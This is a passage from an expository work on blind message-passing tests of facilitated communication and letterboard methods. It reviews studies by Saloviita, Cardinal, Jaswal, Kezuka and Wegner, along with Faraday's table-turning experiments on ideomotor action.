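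Some of the wrong answers in the study were unintelligible, and some matched the facilitator's picture. Others were correctly spelled words for things neither person had seen, which look like guesses by the facilitator. The pairs kept typing spontaneously between tasks, so the test had not stopped them from typing.

The researchers admitted that they had tested only a few people, but they called the result "uncontestable proof of what we can only call facilitator control". That is a strong claim for a study of 12 people at one centre, although these were the 12 most likely to succeed. The facilitators did not know how much they were contributing, and the researchers concluded that people who believe in the method are badly placed to test it on their own.

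### Ruling out other explanations

Other researchers varied the design, often to give the method a better chance of working. Eberlin and colleagues (1993) examined whether people simply needed more practice. According to their abstract, they tested 21 people without facilitation, then with it, and then with it again after 20 hours of training. In both facilitated tests, screening kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions and pictures, so they did not know the answers. No one showed unexpected literacy in the tests, even after the training, although some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training sessions.

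Screens can make a test feel strange, and a facilitator might still see round the edge, as Hans did with the small blinders. Szempruch and Jacobson (1993) avoided both problems by showing each person a picture while the facilitator was out of the room, then having the pair type in their usual setting. According to Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts that summarises the study, none of the 23 participants conveyed the information accurately. Unlike screens, this design relies on the person's memory, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other.

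Other studies used headphones, including one by Hirshoren and Gregory (1995), which tested 22 people with their regular facilitators and used blind raters. According to the critics' summary, only 2 of 192 responses could have come from the people with disabilities. Crews and colleagues (1995) tested eight people. Six passed no messages and two seemed to pass some, although the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

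A case study by Simon and colleagues (1996) addresses another doubt, that the person might not have understood the pictures. They retested a person with moderate developmental delays who had apparently succeeded with facilitation in an earlier study. This time, the person passed no messages through a facilitator who lacked the information, but was 100% accurate when exchanging picture cards. The study tested only one person, but that person clearly had something to communicate.

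Edelson and colleagues (1998) tested the claim that the facilitator only steadies the arm, which implies that a mechanical support should work too. All six participants scored above chance with the human facilitator, but none could type with the device. Two of the six could already type or point without help, so the device itself may have interfered, which weakens the comparison. Kezuka (1997) tested the claim more directly by using a strain gauge to measure the forces between a facilitator and a person with disabilities, and found that the facilitator was supplying pressure around the correct key.

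The critics' list gives a score for each study, such as "0/22" for Hirshoren and Gregory. Adding these scores up would be a mistake, because the "0/32" for one of Kezuka's experiments refers to people without disabilities who took part in a laboratory study of touch.

### Eleven children in Finland

Negative results from selected cases don't rule out that facilitation works for other people, so Saloviita and colleagues tried to test everyone who used it regularly at school in one Finnish city. They found 11 children, aged 7 to 15, in two schools. All had used facilitation for one to three years, and school staff believed six of them had normal or even superior intelligence because of what they had typed.

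The researchers kept the sessions close to ordinary speech therapy. The school's own speech therapist ran them, mostly in her therapy room, and the children used their usual paper keyboards. The schools picked the facilitators they considered most successful. Instead of using a screen, the therapist held the materials out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes. The researchers also accepted approximate spellings and near-synonyms, such as "switchblade" for a pocketknife.

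| Task | What the facilitator knew | Correct answers | Answers containing the facilitator's own cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | The object | 63 of 72 | – |
| Naming objects | Nothing | 1 of 41 | – |
| Naming pictures | Different pictures | 0 of 34 | 13 |
| Describing pictures | One loosely related word | 0 of 35 | 14 |
| Reading words | The same words | 18 of 28 | – |
| Reading words | Different words | 2 of 72 | 35 |
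| Typing their own name | The name, but not where the keys were | 0 of 8 | – |

Altogether, the children were right in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator had the answer and could see the keys, and in 3 of 190 otherwise. One of the three successes was "pocketknife", an object the facilitator had seen in an earlier test, and the same child had just typed "pocketknife" for a ball. The other two were common words, "boy" and "watch", typed among other words that did not fit. They may have been accidents, or a facilitator may have opened their eyes. Peeking could only have raised the score, so the lack of screens does little to weaken a result this close to zero.

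The object tests, like Pfungst's trials, had a weakness in their order. The children saw most of the same objects first with the facilitator blind and then with the facilitator looking, so they had a second try. But in an earlier test with less familiar objects, such as a stapler and a glasses case, they scored 93% on the first attempt with the facilitator looking.

In the reading trials where the facilitator and child had different words, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of 72 trials (49%) and the child's word, or part of it, in two. When both had the same word, it appeared in 18 of 28 trials (64%). With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance, though it might mean that the children contributed a little. If they had contributed much, their own words should also have appeared more than twice in the mismatched trials.

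In the picture-description task, the researchers gave each facilitator a word that fit the picture but gave little information about it. For a rabbit asleep in a cage, the word was "sleeps". Several children typed that a girl was sleeping, and one added that she was in bed and it was night, but nobody mentioned a rabbit. For a turtle under a leaf, the word was "leaf". One boy, whom a psychologist had credited with superior intelligence and a photographic memory, typed without a spelling mistake that a man was reading the newspaper. The Finnish word *lehti* means both "leaf" and "newspaper", so his facilitator had probably misunderstood it.

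In the name test, the facilitators knew the children's names but couldn't see the keys because their eyes were closed. Every attempt came out as nonsense. One boy could write his name correctly with a pen, but the facilitated version contained none of the name's five letters. The therapist then quietly turned the keyboard face down, and seven of nine children kept tapping on the blank side.

Children who had some language of their own did worse with a facilitator than without one. One girl, shown a teddy bear eating honey, typed "ollo illoillo oppi" with a facilitator. Without one, she wrote "Teddyeats honey" in Finnish, missing only a space.

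The therapist who presented the pictures knew what they were, which breaks Pfungst's rule for blind trials. If she gave any cues, they didn't help. The scorers also knew the conditions, but an independent scorer who did not know the conditions checked 26% of the responses and agreed with 99% of the scores.

The researchers reported their results to the schools. The special school gave up facilitation, and the other school carried on as before.

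### What the reviews concluded

Whether a study supports facilitated communication depends almost entirely on whether it controls what the facilitator knows. Saloviita and colleagues cite Mark Mostert's review of research from 1995 to 1999, which found support for the method only in studies where the facilitator had access to the information. For later years, they list three studies with controlled message-passing trials, all negative, and seven observational studies, all positive. In one of the three, Emerson and colleagues (2001) failed to validate the method in controlled trials but still claimed support from everyday clinical experience.

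The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, a body for specialists in aids for people who cannot rely on speech, set up a committee that produced *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a review of the evidence on who writes the messages. The National Autism Center, citing that review and one from 2018, stated in 2026 that research had failed to show that facilitated messages come from the non-speaking person. Schlosser and Prabhu (2024), in *Interrogating Neurotypical Bias in Facilitated Communication*, call the evidence against the method unequivocal. Ralf Schlosser has led several of these reviews, so they are not fully independent, but Mostert reached the same verdict separately. Apart from a few disputed successes, the results of controlled tests count against the method.

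### Letterboards in 2026

Newer methods leave the person's arm free. In the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up a letterboard and the autistic person points to letters. Soma Mukhopadhyay created the Rapid Prompting Method more than 30 years ago while teaching her autistic son Tito, and she still gives lessons in Austin, Texas, according to the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026).

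Letting go of the speller's arm removes one source of cues but leaves others. As the Association of Health Care Journalists explains, the helper may move the board and give spoken or physical prompts. A board that shifts in someone's hand is a large cue compared with the head movements that Hans could follow. A message-passing test would be easy to run and could show whether helpers choose the letters this way. The tester shows the speller a picture that the helper can't see and asks what it is.

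In *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019) searched for such a test and found no study that met their criteria. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* and again found none. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, the first search turned up 108 studies that mentioned the Rapid Prompting Method, and the second turned up 5,856 that mentioned it or its variants.

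Facilitated communication has repeatedly failed controlled tests, but no adequate test of the letterboard methods has been published. Schlosser and colleagues argue that the letterboard methods are similar enough to facilitated communication that people should stop using them until somebody has tested who writes the messages. That is a sensible precaution, though it is based on the similarity rather than on failed tests.

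A message-passing study of a mother and her minimally verbal son, with both blind and open trials, was nearly published in 2018. A journal had accepted it, but the mother then withdrew her consent. The study had begun with several people and was about to appear as a study of one. She had told people in her community that she was taking part, so she felt that others could identify her. The abstract is still online and reports no evidence of authentic communication. This is an unpublished result from a single pair, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

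The methods have spread. The Transmitter, citing the critics' website, counts more than 100 clinics and schools that teach them. In January 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed two non-speaking people who use letterboards or keyboards to the federal autism committee. One of them, Elizabeth Bonker, types on a keyboard that her mother holds. *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (Allen, 2026) reports that the committee has since passed her resolution calling on the health department to pay for training in assisted spelling. Leading professional organisations do not believe that assisted spelling works.

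Some supporters, including on a popular podcast, claim that spellers are telepathic. If the helper were choosing the letters, a speller would seem to know whatever the helper knew, including a number that only the helper had seen. To turn such a demonstration into a mismatched trial, testers would need to show the speller a different number at the same time and see which one was spelled.

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who has studied letterboard users with eye-tracking, objects that Schlosser's criteria were too narrow. He and his co-authors do not want more message-passing studies. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited them to write a commentary, thinks some autistic people may benefit from these methods, particularly those who go on to spell independently. But he calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" for checking who is communicating, provided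 researchers test enough people to see whether it works for some and not for others.

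## Can a blind test give the wrong verdict?

A blind test can fail someone who understands the messages or pass someone who doesn't. The operator at the waterworks might understand the planning system's request and still freeze because her supervisor is watching. Or she might understand none of it and pass because a colleague who took the test that morning told her the answers.

Making a test less likely to pass people who don't understand can make it more likely to fail people who do, and vice versa. Screens, strangers and strict marking keep cues out, but some people will do worse under these conditions than at their own desk. Familiar helpers and relaxed rules put people at ease but may let cues back in. In the dispute over facilitated communication, supporters say blind tests failed people who can communicate, and critics say the few positive studies passed people who cannot.

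### Nerves, strange rooms and missing words

Rosemary Crossley, who introduced facilitated communication, feared that testers would bully people. She wrote that "many people who can speak can be rendered mute by aggressive questioning", and that some people with neurological damage go rigid at a sudden noise, such as the click of a tape recorder. *Analysis of “Who’s Doing the Pointing”*, a post on the critics' website, discusses her fears alongside a 1998 study in which a speech-language pathologist worked with two autistic students during their usual lessons. The pathologist wore sunglasses for a week beforehand to get the students used to them, then put a cardboard cutout inside them for the blind trials. The students didn't comment on the glasses, but their answers still depended on whether she could see. The study doesn't answer every objection, because the pathologist had never facilitated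 with either student before it.

Saloviita and colleagues kept their tests close to ordinary speech therapy and ended a session if a child or facilitator seemed uncomfortable. Nerves should have lowered scores throughout a session, but scores fell sharply only in the blind trials, and nobody noticed the children behaving differently during those trials.

*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) gives a better reason why blind trials might be harder. Children who talk get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't know. Nonspeaking children miss this practice, and their letterboard lessons cover material the helper already knows. A blind trial may therefore be a new kind of task for them. Like nervousness, unfamiliarity could explain silence or nonsense, but not an answer that names the picture the helper saw. If unfamiliarity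 is the problem, practice should help, which researchers can test.

Douglas Biklen, who brought the method to the United States, suggested that people might know what a picture shows but be unable to produce the exact word on command. Saloviita and colleagues therefore let the children describe some pictures in their own words, but the children did no better. The words also came readily when the facilitator could see the object.

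Another suggestion was that the children had trouble starting and stopping movements. To check this, the therapist asked ten of them to point without a facilitator. Eight pointed correctly to all ten pictures she named. Only two could point to the letters and numbers she named, and the rest failed every time. Six children could therefore point accurately but could not pick out a letter, although the adults around them believed they had been typing for at least a year.

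### The insult of being tested

Some supporters of facilitated communication object to the test itself. In *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, Melanie Heyworth, Timothy Chan and Wenn Lawson write that "reducing communication to clinically measurable message passing is reductive". They say researchers commit "epistemological violence" when they insist that facilitator influence is the only possible explanation for a failed test. The term means presenting as fact an interpretation that assumes the people studied are inferior. Chan, who uses facilitated communication, conceived the article.

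Tests can underestimate the people who take them. In some research, nonspeaking autistic people scored much higher on visual puzzles than on intelligence tests that depend on language, so the language-based tests had underestimated how well they could reason.

Presuming that someone is competent is also a good way to treat them, since it means talking to them and teaching them, but it can't show who chose the letters. A mismatched trial tests what the facilitator contributes. It doesn't assume that the person is incompetent, because a person who types the name of their own picture passes. The Association for Behavior Analysis International's *Statement on Facilitated Communication, 1995* warns that the method "directly threatens the human and civil rights of the person" supposedly speaking. Heyworth and her co-authors believe that banning the method violates the same right to speak for oneself.

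They also point to people who began with physical support and now type without it. This would be strong evidence if the typing were fully independent. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, a list on the critics' website, replies that in the best-known cases a helper still sits close enough to give cues. It quotes the researcher Pat Mirenda, who had described several of these people as independent typists but wrote in 2014 that her advocacy had "biased me to interpret what I saw on videotapes as independent typing". She added that even real independence would not show that facilitation had caused it.

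### Students who did better alone

A helper can also make someone fail a test they could pass alone. James Bebko, Adrienne Perry and Susan Bryson found this in a 1996 study described in Boynton's *Abdication Patterns in FCed Individuals* (2025). They tested 20 students with and without facilitation, and with facilitators who did or did not know the answer. In one task, a student looked at a picture or word for a few seconds, then picked its match from a set of five. The hardest level was spelling the word for a picture. No student got that far, despite reports that they could spell fluently with a facilitator.

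Some of the students who communicated best on their own did worse when they had a facilitator who didn't know the answer. Bebko and colleagues called this pattern "abdication", because the students "turned over a degree of responsibility for the communication to the facilitator". Their attention wandered during facilitation, but not when they worked alone. The unaided trials showed that these students recognised the pictures, but if the researchers had run only blind facilitated trials, they might have concluded that the students didn't.

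In another task, the students heard a word and pointed, with facilitation, to one of three pictures. The facilitator wore headphones and heard the same word, a different word or a neutral one. Nine students scored above chance, and their scores didn't depend on whether the facilitator had heard the same word. This is evidence that those students understood some spoken words and could show it with a facilitator present. But the researchers didn't try this task without facilitation, so the students may not have needed the help. The facilitators also knew that they might hear a different word, which made them more cautious and may have left the students freer to point for themselves.

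In a follow-up seven months later, Bebko and colleagues found that facilitators had more influence the longer they had been facilitating. Supporters want tests to use a facilitator the person knows well. That may calm the person, but such a facilitator is also the most likely to influence the person's answers.

### Correct answers after practice

*Investigation of authorship in facilitated communication* (Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham, 1996), which supporters often cite as proof, tested 43 students with 31 facilitators. While the facilitator was out of the room, a recorder showed the student a word picked at random from a list of 100, read it aloud, explained it and put the card away. The facilitator then came in and supported the student's typing. The recorder wrote down the letters, and only perfect spellings counted. In *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham’s 1996 Study Prove Authorship in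 FC?*, Boynton (2026) calculates that each student had 90 such trials over six weeks, for about 3,800 usable trials in all.

Cardinal and colleagues concluded that some students could pass accurate information to a facilitator who didn't know the word. They also concluded that practice helped, which could partly explain why people had failed in other studies. But they published percentages and averages without the number of correct answers. When Boynton asked Cardinal for those numbers in 2025, he could not supply them. He also told her that the study was never meant to test authorship, despite its title.

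Boynton's main criticism is that the facilitators had seen the list. Cardinal and colleagues put the odds of guessing a word at 1 in 100, but the first letter narrows the choice. Only one word on the list began with *k* ("key"), and only two began with *a* ("arm" and "apple"). She thinks this helps even if the student hits the first letter by accident, but it doesn't, because an accidental *k* carries no information about the word on the card. A facilitator who completes it as "key" will still be right only about once in 100 trials. The list matters when the first letter comes from someone who knows the word. A student who remembered only that the word began with *k* could get full credit, because the facilitator could supply the rest.

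The recorder was a more serious source of leaks, because they knew the word and stayed in the room, which breaks Pfungst's rule for blind trials. Boynton notes that observers were present to check the procedure only about a third of the time.

Boynton reports that 71% of the wrong answers were unrecognisable, 13% were correctly spelled words other than the target, and 14% were recognisable misspellings of the target. She thinks the correctly spelled words were facilitators' guesses, which is plausible because some of them were on the list. The misspellings are harder for her to explain, because a facilitator who doesn't know the word can come close to it only by luck. Some information therefore probably reached the facilitator from the student or the recorder.

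Cardinal and colleagues said they left out mismatched trials so that "the facilitator was not competing with the facilitated communication user" to produce the word. Boynton reasonably asks what prevents that competition in everyday use. A repeat of the study could include mismatched trials, keep the word list from the facilitators and send the recorder out of the room. If students still succeeded, the case for practice would be strong.

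In *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation* (*Disability Studies Quarterly*, 2001), Olney turned the test into a computer game. Nine people matched words to definitions by choosing one of four letters, so guessing would get about 25% right. For blind trials, Olney turned the screen away from the facilitator. The players could refuse a blind trial or stop one at any point. Four of the nine scored above chance, with between 41% and 70% correct.

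Letting players stop early may have raised the scores. The four successful players started twelve blind games, and Olney analysed only the six in which they gave at least ten answers. If players tended to stop when they were doing badly, their worst games were left out. Olney could also see the screen, the player and the facilitator, and acknowledged that accidental cueing was "unlikely, but not impossible".

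Afterwards, the four players tried ten items each without facilitation and scored 30%, 10%, 50% and 0%. The man who scored 50%, named in the study as Gary, was recorded as able to read but not understand what he read. He may well have understood more than earlier testers thought. The other three scores give little sign of reading. Olney judged it "premature to close the book on FC" and wanted researchers to assess each person separately. Gary's result supports doing so, but he achieved it without a facilitator.

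### Looking before pointing

Jaswal and colleagues hid nothing from the helper when they tried to find out who was choosing the letters. Nine autistic letterboard users, all with more than two years' experience, wore eye-trackers while an assistant read them a short lesson on either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii. She then asked each of them roughly 24 questions and held up the board while they pointed to letters.

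They pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct for the word they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, though this ranged from 32% to 99% across individuals. They typically looked about half a second before pointing. They paused longer before a new word than within one, and were quicker with pairs of letters that are common in English. Fluent typists show similar patterns.

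Jaswal and colleagues argue that cueing is very unlikely to produce this. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 choices, and the user would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. That should be slow and lead to mistakes. Six of the nine users never looked at the assistant while spelling.

This argument works against a code with 26 separate signals, but a helper doesn't need such a code. According to *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, small movements of a hand-held board could affect where a person seems to look and point. A person following the board's movements wouldn't have to decode anything. The timing patterns are also ambiguous, because the helper knows English spelling too. If she were guiding the letters, she might also pause between words and move faster through common letter pairs.

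The accuracy figure has a similar weakness. A letter counted as correct if it fitted the word that was eventually spelled, whoever had chosen that word. The assistant had read the lesson and knew the answers to the factual questions. The eye-tracking shows that the users often looked at the letters, which most of the Finnish children did not do, but a person can look at a letter because someone has directed them to it. If another person had read the lesson while the assistant was out of the room, the same equipment could have recorded a blind test.

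Jaswal and colleagues were careful to call cueing only "unlikely", and they did not say that every nonspeaking autistic person can learn to use a letterboard. They also said that the assistant sometimes influenced users, for example by saying a word aloud before the user had finished spelling it. They compared this to speaking people finishing each other's sentences. The comparison is fair for people who can object to a wrong ending, but a letterboard user may have to object through the same assistant.

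### When the message refuses the test

Boynton writes that facilitators today strongly resist blind tests, and that some call a test unfair to their clients if the facilitator doesn't know the material. Heyworth and her co-authors complain that the case against facilitated communication rests largely on research from the 1990s. That is mostly true, but the remedy is new tests, which require facilitators who will take part.

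A refusal is harder to handle when it comes through the disputed method. Suppose a tester proposes a blind trial and the pair types, "I refuse, this is insulting." The tester should respect that if the person wrote it, but if the facilitator unknowingly wrote it, nobody has heard from the person. The tester can't tell from the typed words alone who wrote them, and the same is true of a typed "yes."

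Saloviita and colleagues came across a message of this kind before their main tests. When they asked one boy why he did not facilitate with everyone, he appeared to type, without a mistake, that not everyone could do it and he wanted "to be sure that I will be understood right". This is a sensible reason to insist on a trusted helper, but the same boy's name came out as nonsense when his facilitator's eyes were closed.

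A facilitator's refusal to take a blind test should not be counted as a failure. The refusal alone is weak evidence about who is typing, because a facilitator may refuse out of fear of the result or because they sincerely find the test insulting. The message remains unverified, and how much that matters depends on what people want to do with it. If it asks for soup, they can offer soup and see whether the person eats it. If it accuses a parent of abuse, they should look for other evidence before acting on it as the child's word.

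People can also refuse physically. Four of the Finnish children sometimes resisted facilitation by force or by spitting and kicking, and the researchers stopped when a child resisted during the tests. This refusal was clearly the children's own, but they may have been rejecting the facilitation more than the test, since staff had seen some of them resist on ordinary school days.

The researchers excused another child after the first task because her mother placed great importance on the typed messages and school staff worried about how more negative results would affect the mother. This was kind to the mother, but it didn't help establish whether the messages were the child's own.

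### What makes a test fair

Crossley had her own conditions for a fair test. The helper should be trained and already communicate fluently with the person. The person should accept that there is a good reason for the test, agree to it, and have the skills and experience the task requires. Testers can meet most of these conditions while keeping the helper blind. For consent, they need to get a guardian's permission and watch for any sign that the person wants to stop.

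The test should use a task the person has already shown they can do, preferably without the helper. A person who can match pictures alone can take a blind test with pictures. If they have named pictures only with a helper who could also see the pictures, this shows only that the pair can do it. Practice is fine as long as nobody who will be at the test learns the answers.

Testers should also mix in trials without the blind, as Pfungst did with Hans, and not announce which kind comes next. If scores are low in both kinds, the task may be too hard or the person may be nervous. If scores are low only in the blind trials, the helper was probably supplying the answers. Cardinal and colleagues kept the word from the facilitator in every facilitated trial, so they could not make this comparison.

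Finally, the verdict should cover only what the test covered. If a pair fails to name pictures, the tester can say that the person's information did not get through that helper in that task, but not that the person has nothing to communicate, since some students did better alone. A pass is limited in the same way. Behaviorist Book Club reprints the summary of a 1994 study in which researchers asked seven students about an activity they had just finished. In two trials, one student passed on correct information that the facilitator didn't have. That is evidence that those two messages came from the student, but it doesn't show that everything the student had typed before did.

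## Why do people misjudge their own part in passing on a message?

Most of the facilitators who failed blind tests were sincere, as were the questioners whose heads jerked when Clever Hans reached the right number. They supplied the answers without realizing it. A person can also make the opposite mistake, believing they understood a message when they only passed it on. Both mistakes matter when testing a relay, because the easiest way to find out what someone contributed or understood is to ask them, and their answer may be wrong.

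### Faraday and the turning tables

The physiologist William Carpenter coined the word "ideomotor" in 1852. An ideomotor action is a small movement that comes from an idea or expectation, without a feeling of having willed it. For example, someone holding a weight on a string over the words "yes" and "no" may think of one word and see the weight start to swing toward it, even while trying to keep it still.

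At about the same time, people were sitting around tables with their hands on top, waiting for the tables to turn, which they often did. The sitters attributed the movement to electricity, magnetism, the Earth's rotation or the devil. The physicist Michael Faraday suspected that the sitters' own muscles were moving the tables, and he described his tests in a letter, *Faraday to the Editor of the Times 28 June 1853*.

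He first put a bundle of materials, including sandpaper, glass, clay and tinfoil, between the sitter's hand and the table. The table turned as usual, so nobody could object that his apparatus had blocked the force. Then he built a pointer to find out whether the table moved the hands or the hands moved the table. The sitter's hands rested on cardboard that could slide over the tabletop. A light lever pivoted on the table, with its short arm fixed to the cardboard and its long arm as the pointer.

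Suppose the sitter wanted the table to go left. If the table moved first, it would carry the pivot left while the hands held the cardboard back, and the pointer would swing left. If the hands moved first, they would pull the short arm left, and the pointer would swing right.

The pointer wavered when the sitters could not see it, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Even when the table stayed still, their hands were pushing in the direction they wanted it to go. Faraday thought their fingers became too stiff and numb from long pressing to feel the push building up. When the sitters could see the pointer, it stayed steady and the table stopped turning, even though they kept trying earnestly.

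Faraday gave no counts in the letter, but he compared the same people with and without a view of the pointer and wrote that the effect always stopped once they trusted the pointer. He also answered the objection that the cardboard might move by itself and drag the hands along. He replied that the cardboard could be as thin as a sheet of paper, or in principle no more than the skin of the fingers. If the objection were right, a person holding their fingers in the air ought then to be pulled about the room.

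### Measuring the facilitator's part

Ideomotor action was an obvious candidate for explaining facilitated communication. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch, Shane and colleagues (1998) taught the method to 40 college students with a commercial training video. The students then facilitated for a woman who was working with the researchers. They had been led to believe that she was developmentally disabled and could not speak.

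All 40 students produced answers that they credited at least partly to the woman, and most credited their answers entirely to her. In 89% of cases, students typed information that the researchers had given them, most of which the woman did not know. The students had only just learned the method, so people can evidently write someone else's messages unknowingly without years of practice or a bond with a particular client. Students who responded more strongly in a pendulum test also tended to produce more in the typing test. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference to their responses.

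Emiko Kezuka's 1997 strain-gauge study also examined how a facilitator and a partner learn to work together. *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, on the critics' website, describes the study in detail. Kezuka's main participant was a girl known as J, whose family and teachers had supported her typing for more than six years. With them she produced letters, poetry, essays and arithmetic. She could press keys by herself but had never written a message on her own.

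J and her mother played a "telepathy game" in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. J was right when her mother could see the card. In some trials, Kezuka joined J's finger to her mother's hand with a rod that measured force, and recorded muscle activity in both. The mother's force on the rod held J's finger back when it moved away from the right key and pulled it back when it went past. According to another post on the critics' website, *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, the mother's pressure eased when the finger was over the key, and J had learned to press at that moment. Viewed frame by frame, the video showed J's finger making several quick movements above the keyboard before it came down.

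J was therefore skilled at following cues, much as Hans was, rather than at spelling. Kezuka thought that facilitators and their partners learn this process together. The facilitator's tugs may be obvious at first and shrink as the partner gets better at following them.

People without disabilities could play the game too. Some receivers said their hand felt heavy once it had passed the right answer. Kezuka concludes in her abstract, reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, that any message could appear to come from a person using the method, whatever that person knows. Measurements on one long-practised pair are enough to show that this can happen, but the blind tests are better evidence of how often it does.

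### Trying to answer at random

Facilitators are told to support the arm without influencing the message. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) asked whether anyone can follow such an instruction. In their first experiment, they had 64 Harvard students answer 28 recorded yes-or-no questions as randomly as possible. Each student sat alone at a keyboard with the screen off. Twenty questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and eight were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat.

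Random answers would have been right about half the time. The students were right on 82% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones. The hard questions served as a check, because people can't be drawn towards an answer they don't know.

In this experiment, the students were better at noticing that this was happening than at controlling it. Most of them noticed, and on average they guessed that they had been right 70% of the time, close to the true figure of 74%.

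Misunderstanding what "random" meant does not seem to explain the result. The researchers gave another 16 students a fuller explanation, including advice to flip a coin in their heads, and a five-minute discussion. Those students still got 64% of the easy questions right, against 48% of the hard ones. Travellers waiting for trains at Boston's South Station scored 90% on the easy questions and 49% on the hard ones, so the result was not peculiar to Harvard students anxious to be correct.

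The second experiment used 60 new students, and the researchers told 27 of them that the most random answerers could win $50. Overall, students answered 65% of easy questions and 54% of hard ones correctly, and the prize made no significant difference. But it did make students more convinced that they had answered randomly. Those with a chance of winning estimated that they had been right 52% of the time, which would be almost perfectly random, when the true figure was 64%. The others estimated 57% and scored 60%.

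Students who answered within a second of the end of the question gave close to random answers. Wegner and colleagues suggest that these students pressed a key before the right answer came to mind. If so, people can most reliably keep their knowledge out of an answer by not taking in the question.

### Reading a partner who heard nothing

The third experiment added a partner to whom the student could attribute the answers. The student placed two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner's fingers rested lightly on top. In front of the student, the experimenter told the partner to think of each answer but not to press. The student was supposed to sense tiny movements in the partner's fingers and press the key the partner wanted. The partner, who worked for the researchers, heard only question numbers and a prompt to answer, but the student believed they were both hearing the questions.

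The 19 students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. When the researchers asked how much the partner had influenced the answers, the students said 36% on average. No student gave the correct figure, which was zero, and six said more than half. Students who believed more strongly that facilitated communication works tended to credit the partner with more influence, with a correlation of .80 out of a possible 1.

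That correlation comes from only 19 people, and the researchers asked about belief after the task, so students who felt the session had gone well might have come to believe in the method for that reason. The fourth experiment addressed this by changing beliefs beforehand. Each of 66 students watched one of two short films cut from the same television documentary, one presenting the method as an accepted innovation and the other debunking it. Students who saw the favourable film attributed 41% of the influence to their partners, compared with 24% for those who saw the critical one. The films had no significant effect on how many easy questions students got right.

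Weak belief in the method was enough to produce this difference. Even after the favourable film, students rated their agreement that the method works at 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 9, below the midpoint. But they were more likely than the others to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they responded. The experimenter told students who saw the critical film that the method might still work with people who have no disabilities, which may partly explain why their figure stayed well above zero.

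The researchers also considered whether students answered correctly out of politeness, since a wrong answer would make the partner look ignorant. They told some students that the partner's questions were too faint to hear consciously, so the partner could not know whether an answer was right. Those students got just as many easy questions right and gave their partners just as much credit.

In the fifth experiment, 39 of the 70 students did not touch their partner. The partner sat facing away from the screen, and the student tried to sense the answers by empathy. These students were right on 94% of easy questions but still attributed 32% of the influence to the partner. Students who had the partner's fingers on theirs attributed 43%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Of the five experiments, this one is the most similar to the situation of a relay, who has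 no physical contact with the system whose message they carry.

| Experiment | Task | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Influence credited to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer at random | 82% | 54% | – |
| 2 | Answer at random, some for a prize | 65% | 54% | – |
| 3 | Sense the partner's fingers | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | The same, after a film | 82% | 51% | 41% (favourable film), 24% (critical film) |
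| 5 | Sense by touch or empathy | 93% | 55% | 43% (touch), 32% (no touch) |

Wegner's students took most of the credit for their answers, while most of the students in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues gave all the credit to the other person. One likely reason is that Wegner's students never saw how their answers were turning out, whereas a facilitator watches sensible words appear on a screen, and each word seems like further proof that the other person is speaking.

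Janyce Boynton, the former facilitator whose student appeared to accuse her own parents of abuse, described how this felt in The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016). Her training had left her feeling that she was the only person the student trusted, and she began to wonder whether the student had been abused. When the typing seemed to confirm it, she was naturally alarmed, and her alarm made the message feel more real, a process she called "a circle."

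### Doing something and knowing who did it

Wegner and colleagues divide facilitated communication into two steps. In action production, the facilitator's own knowledge gets into the typing. In action projection, the facilitator credits the result to the other person. Wegner and colleagues think the two steps need not share one explanation, because people can do something complicated without knowing they are doing it. In their view, people judge separately whether they did something, from clues such as what they were thinking just beforehand, what they felt in their muscles, and whether somebody else could have done it. The feeling from the muscles is often faint, and if somebody else could plausibly have done it, people may credit that person instead.

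In all three experiments with a partner, the number of easy questions a student got right was unrelated to how much credit the partner received. This is limited evidence for two separate steps, because nearly everyone scored around 90%, which left too little variation for a correlation to show clearly. The films are better evidence because they changed how much credit people gave without changing what those people did.

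The division also explains why Wegner and colleagues doubt that ideomotor action is enough to produce these messages. Ideomotor movements are small and brief. They can swing a pendulum or ease the pressure on a finger, but typing a letter or poem takes hundreds of key presses in the right order, and somebody has to keep track of the sentence. Wegner and colleagues suggest that facilitators compose such messages with the abilities they use for any deliberate writing, and are mistaken only about whose writing it is.

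The two accounts can be combined. A facilitator could choose a letter through ordinary thinking, and small movements could then carry that choice to the other person's finger, as Kezuka measured. The 1998 pendulum result supports the role of small movements but does little to explain where the sentences come from.

Nobody in the *Clever Hands* experiments wrote a sentence, but Wegner and colleagues argue that a long message could grow out of many small decisions. They mention facilitators who type the first letters of a word to get the person started, or finish a word once they see where it is heading. The critics' post on the ideomotor response quotes a related point that the psychologist Genae Hall made in 1993. Besides supporting the arm and hand, a facilitator has to keep up a typing rhythm and pull back from obvious errors, and someone that busy could easily overlook their own influence.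 Hall's point is about attention, but pulling back from an error also requires some idea of which letter should come next.

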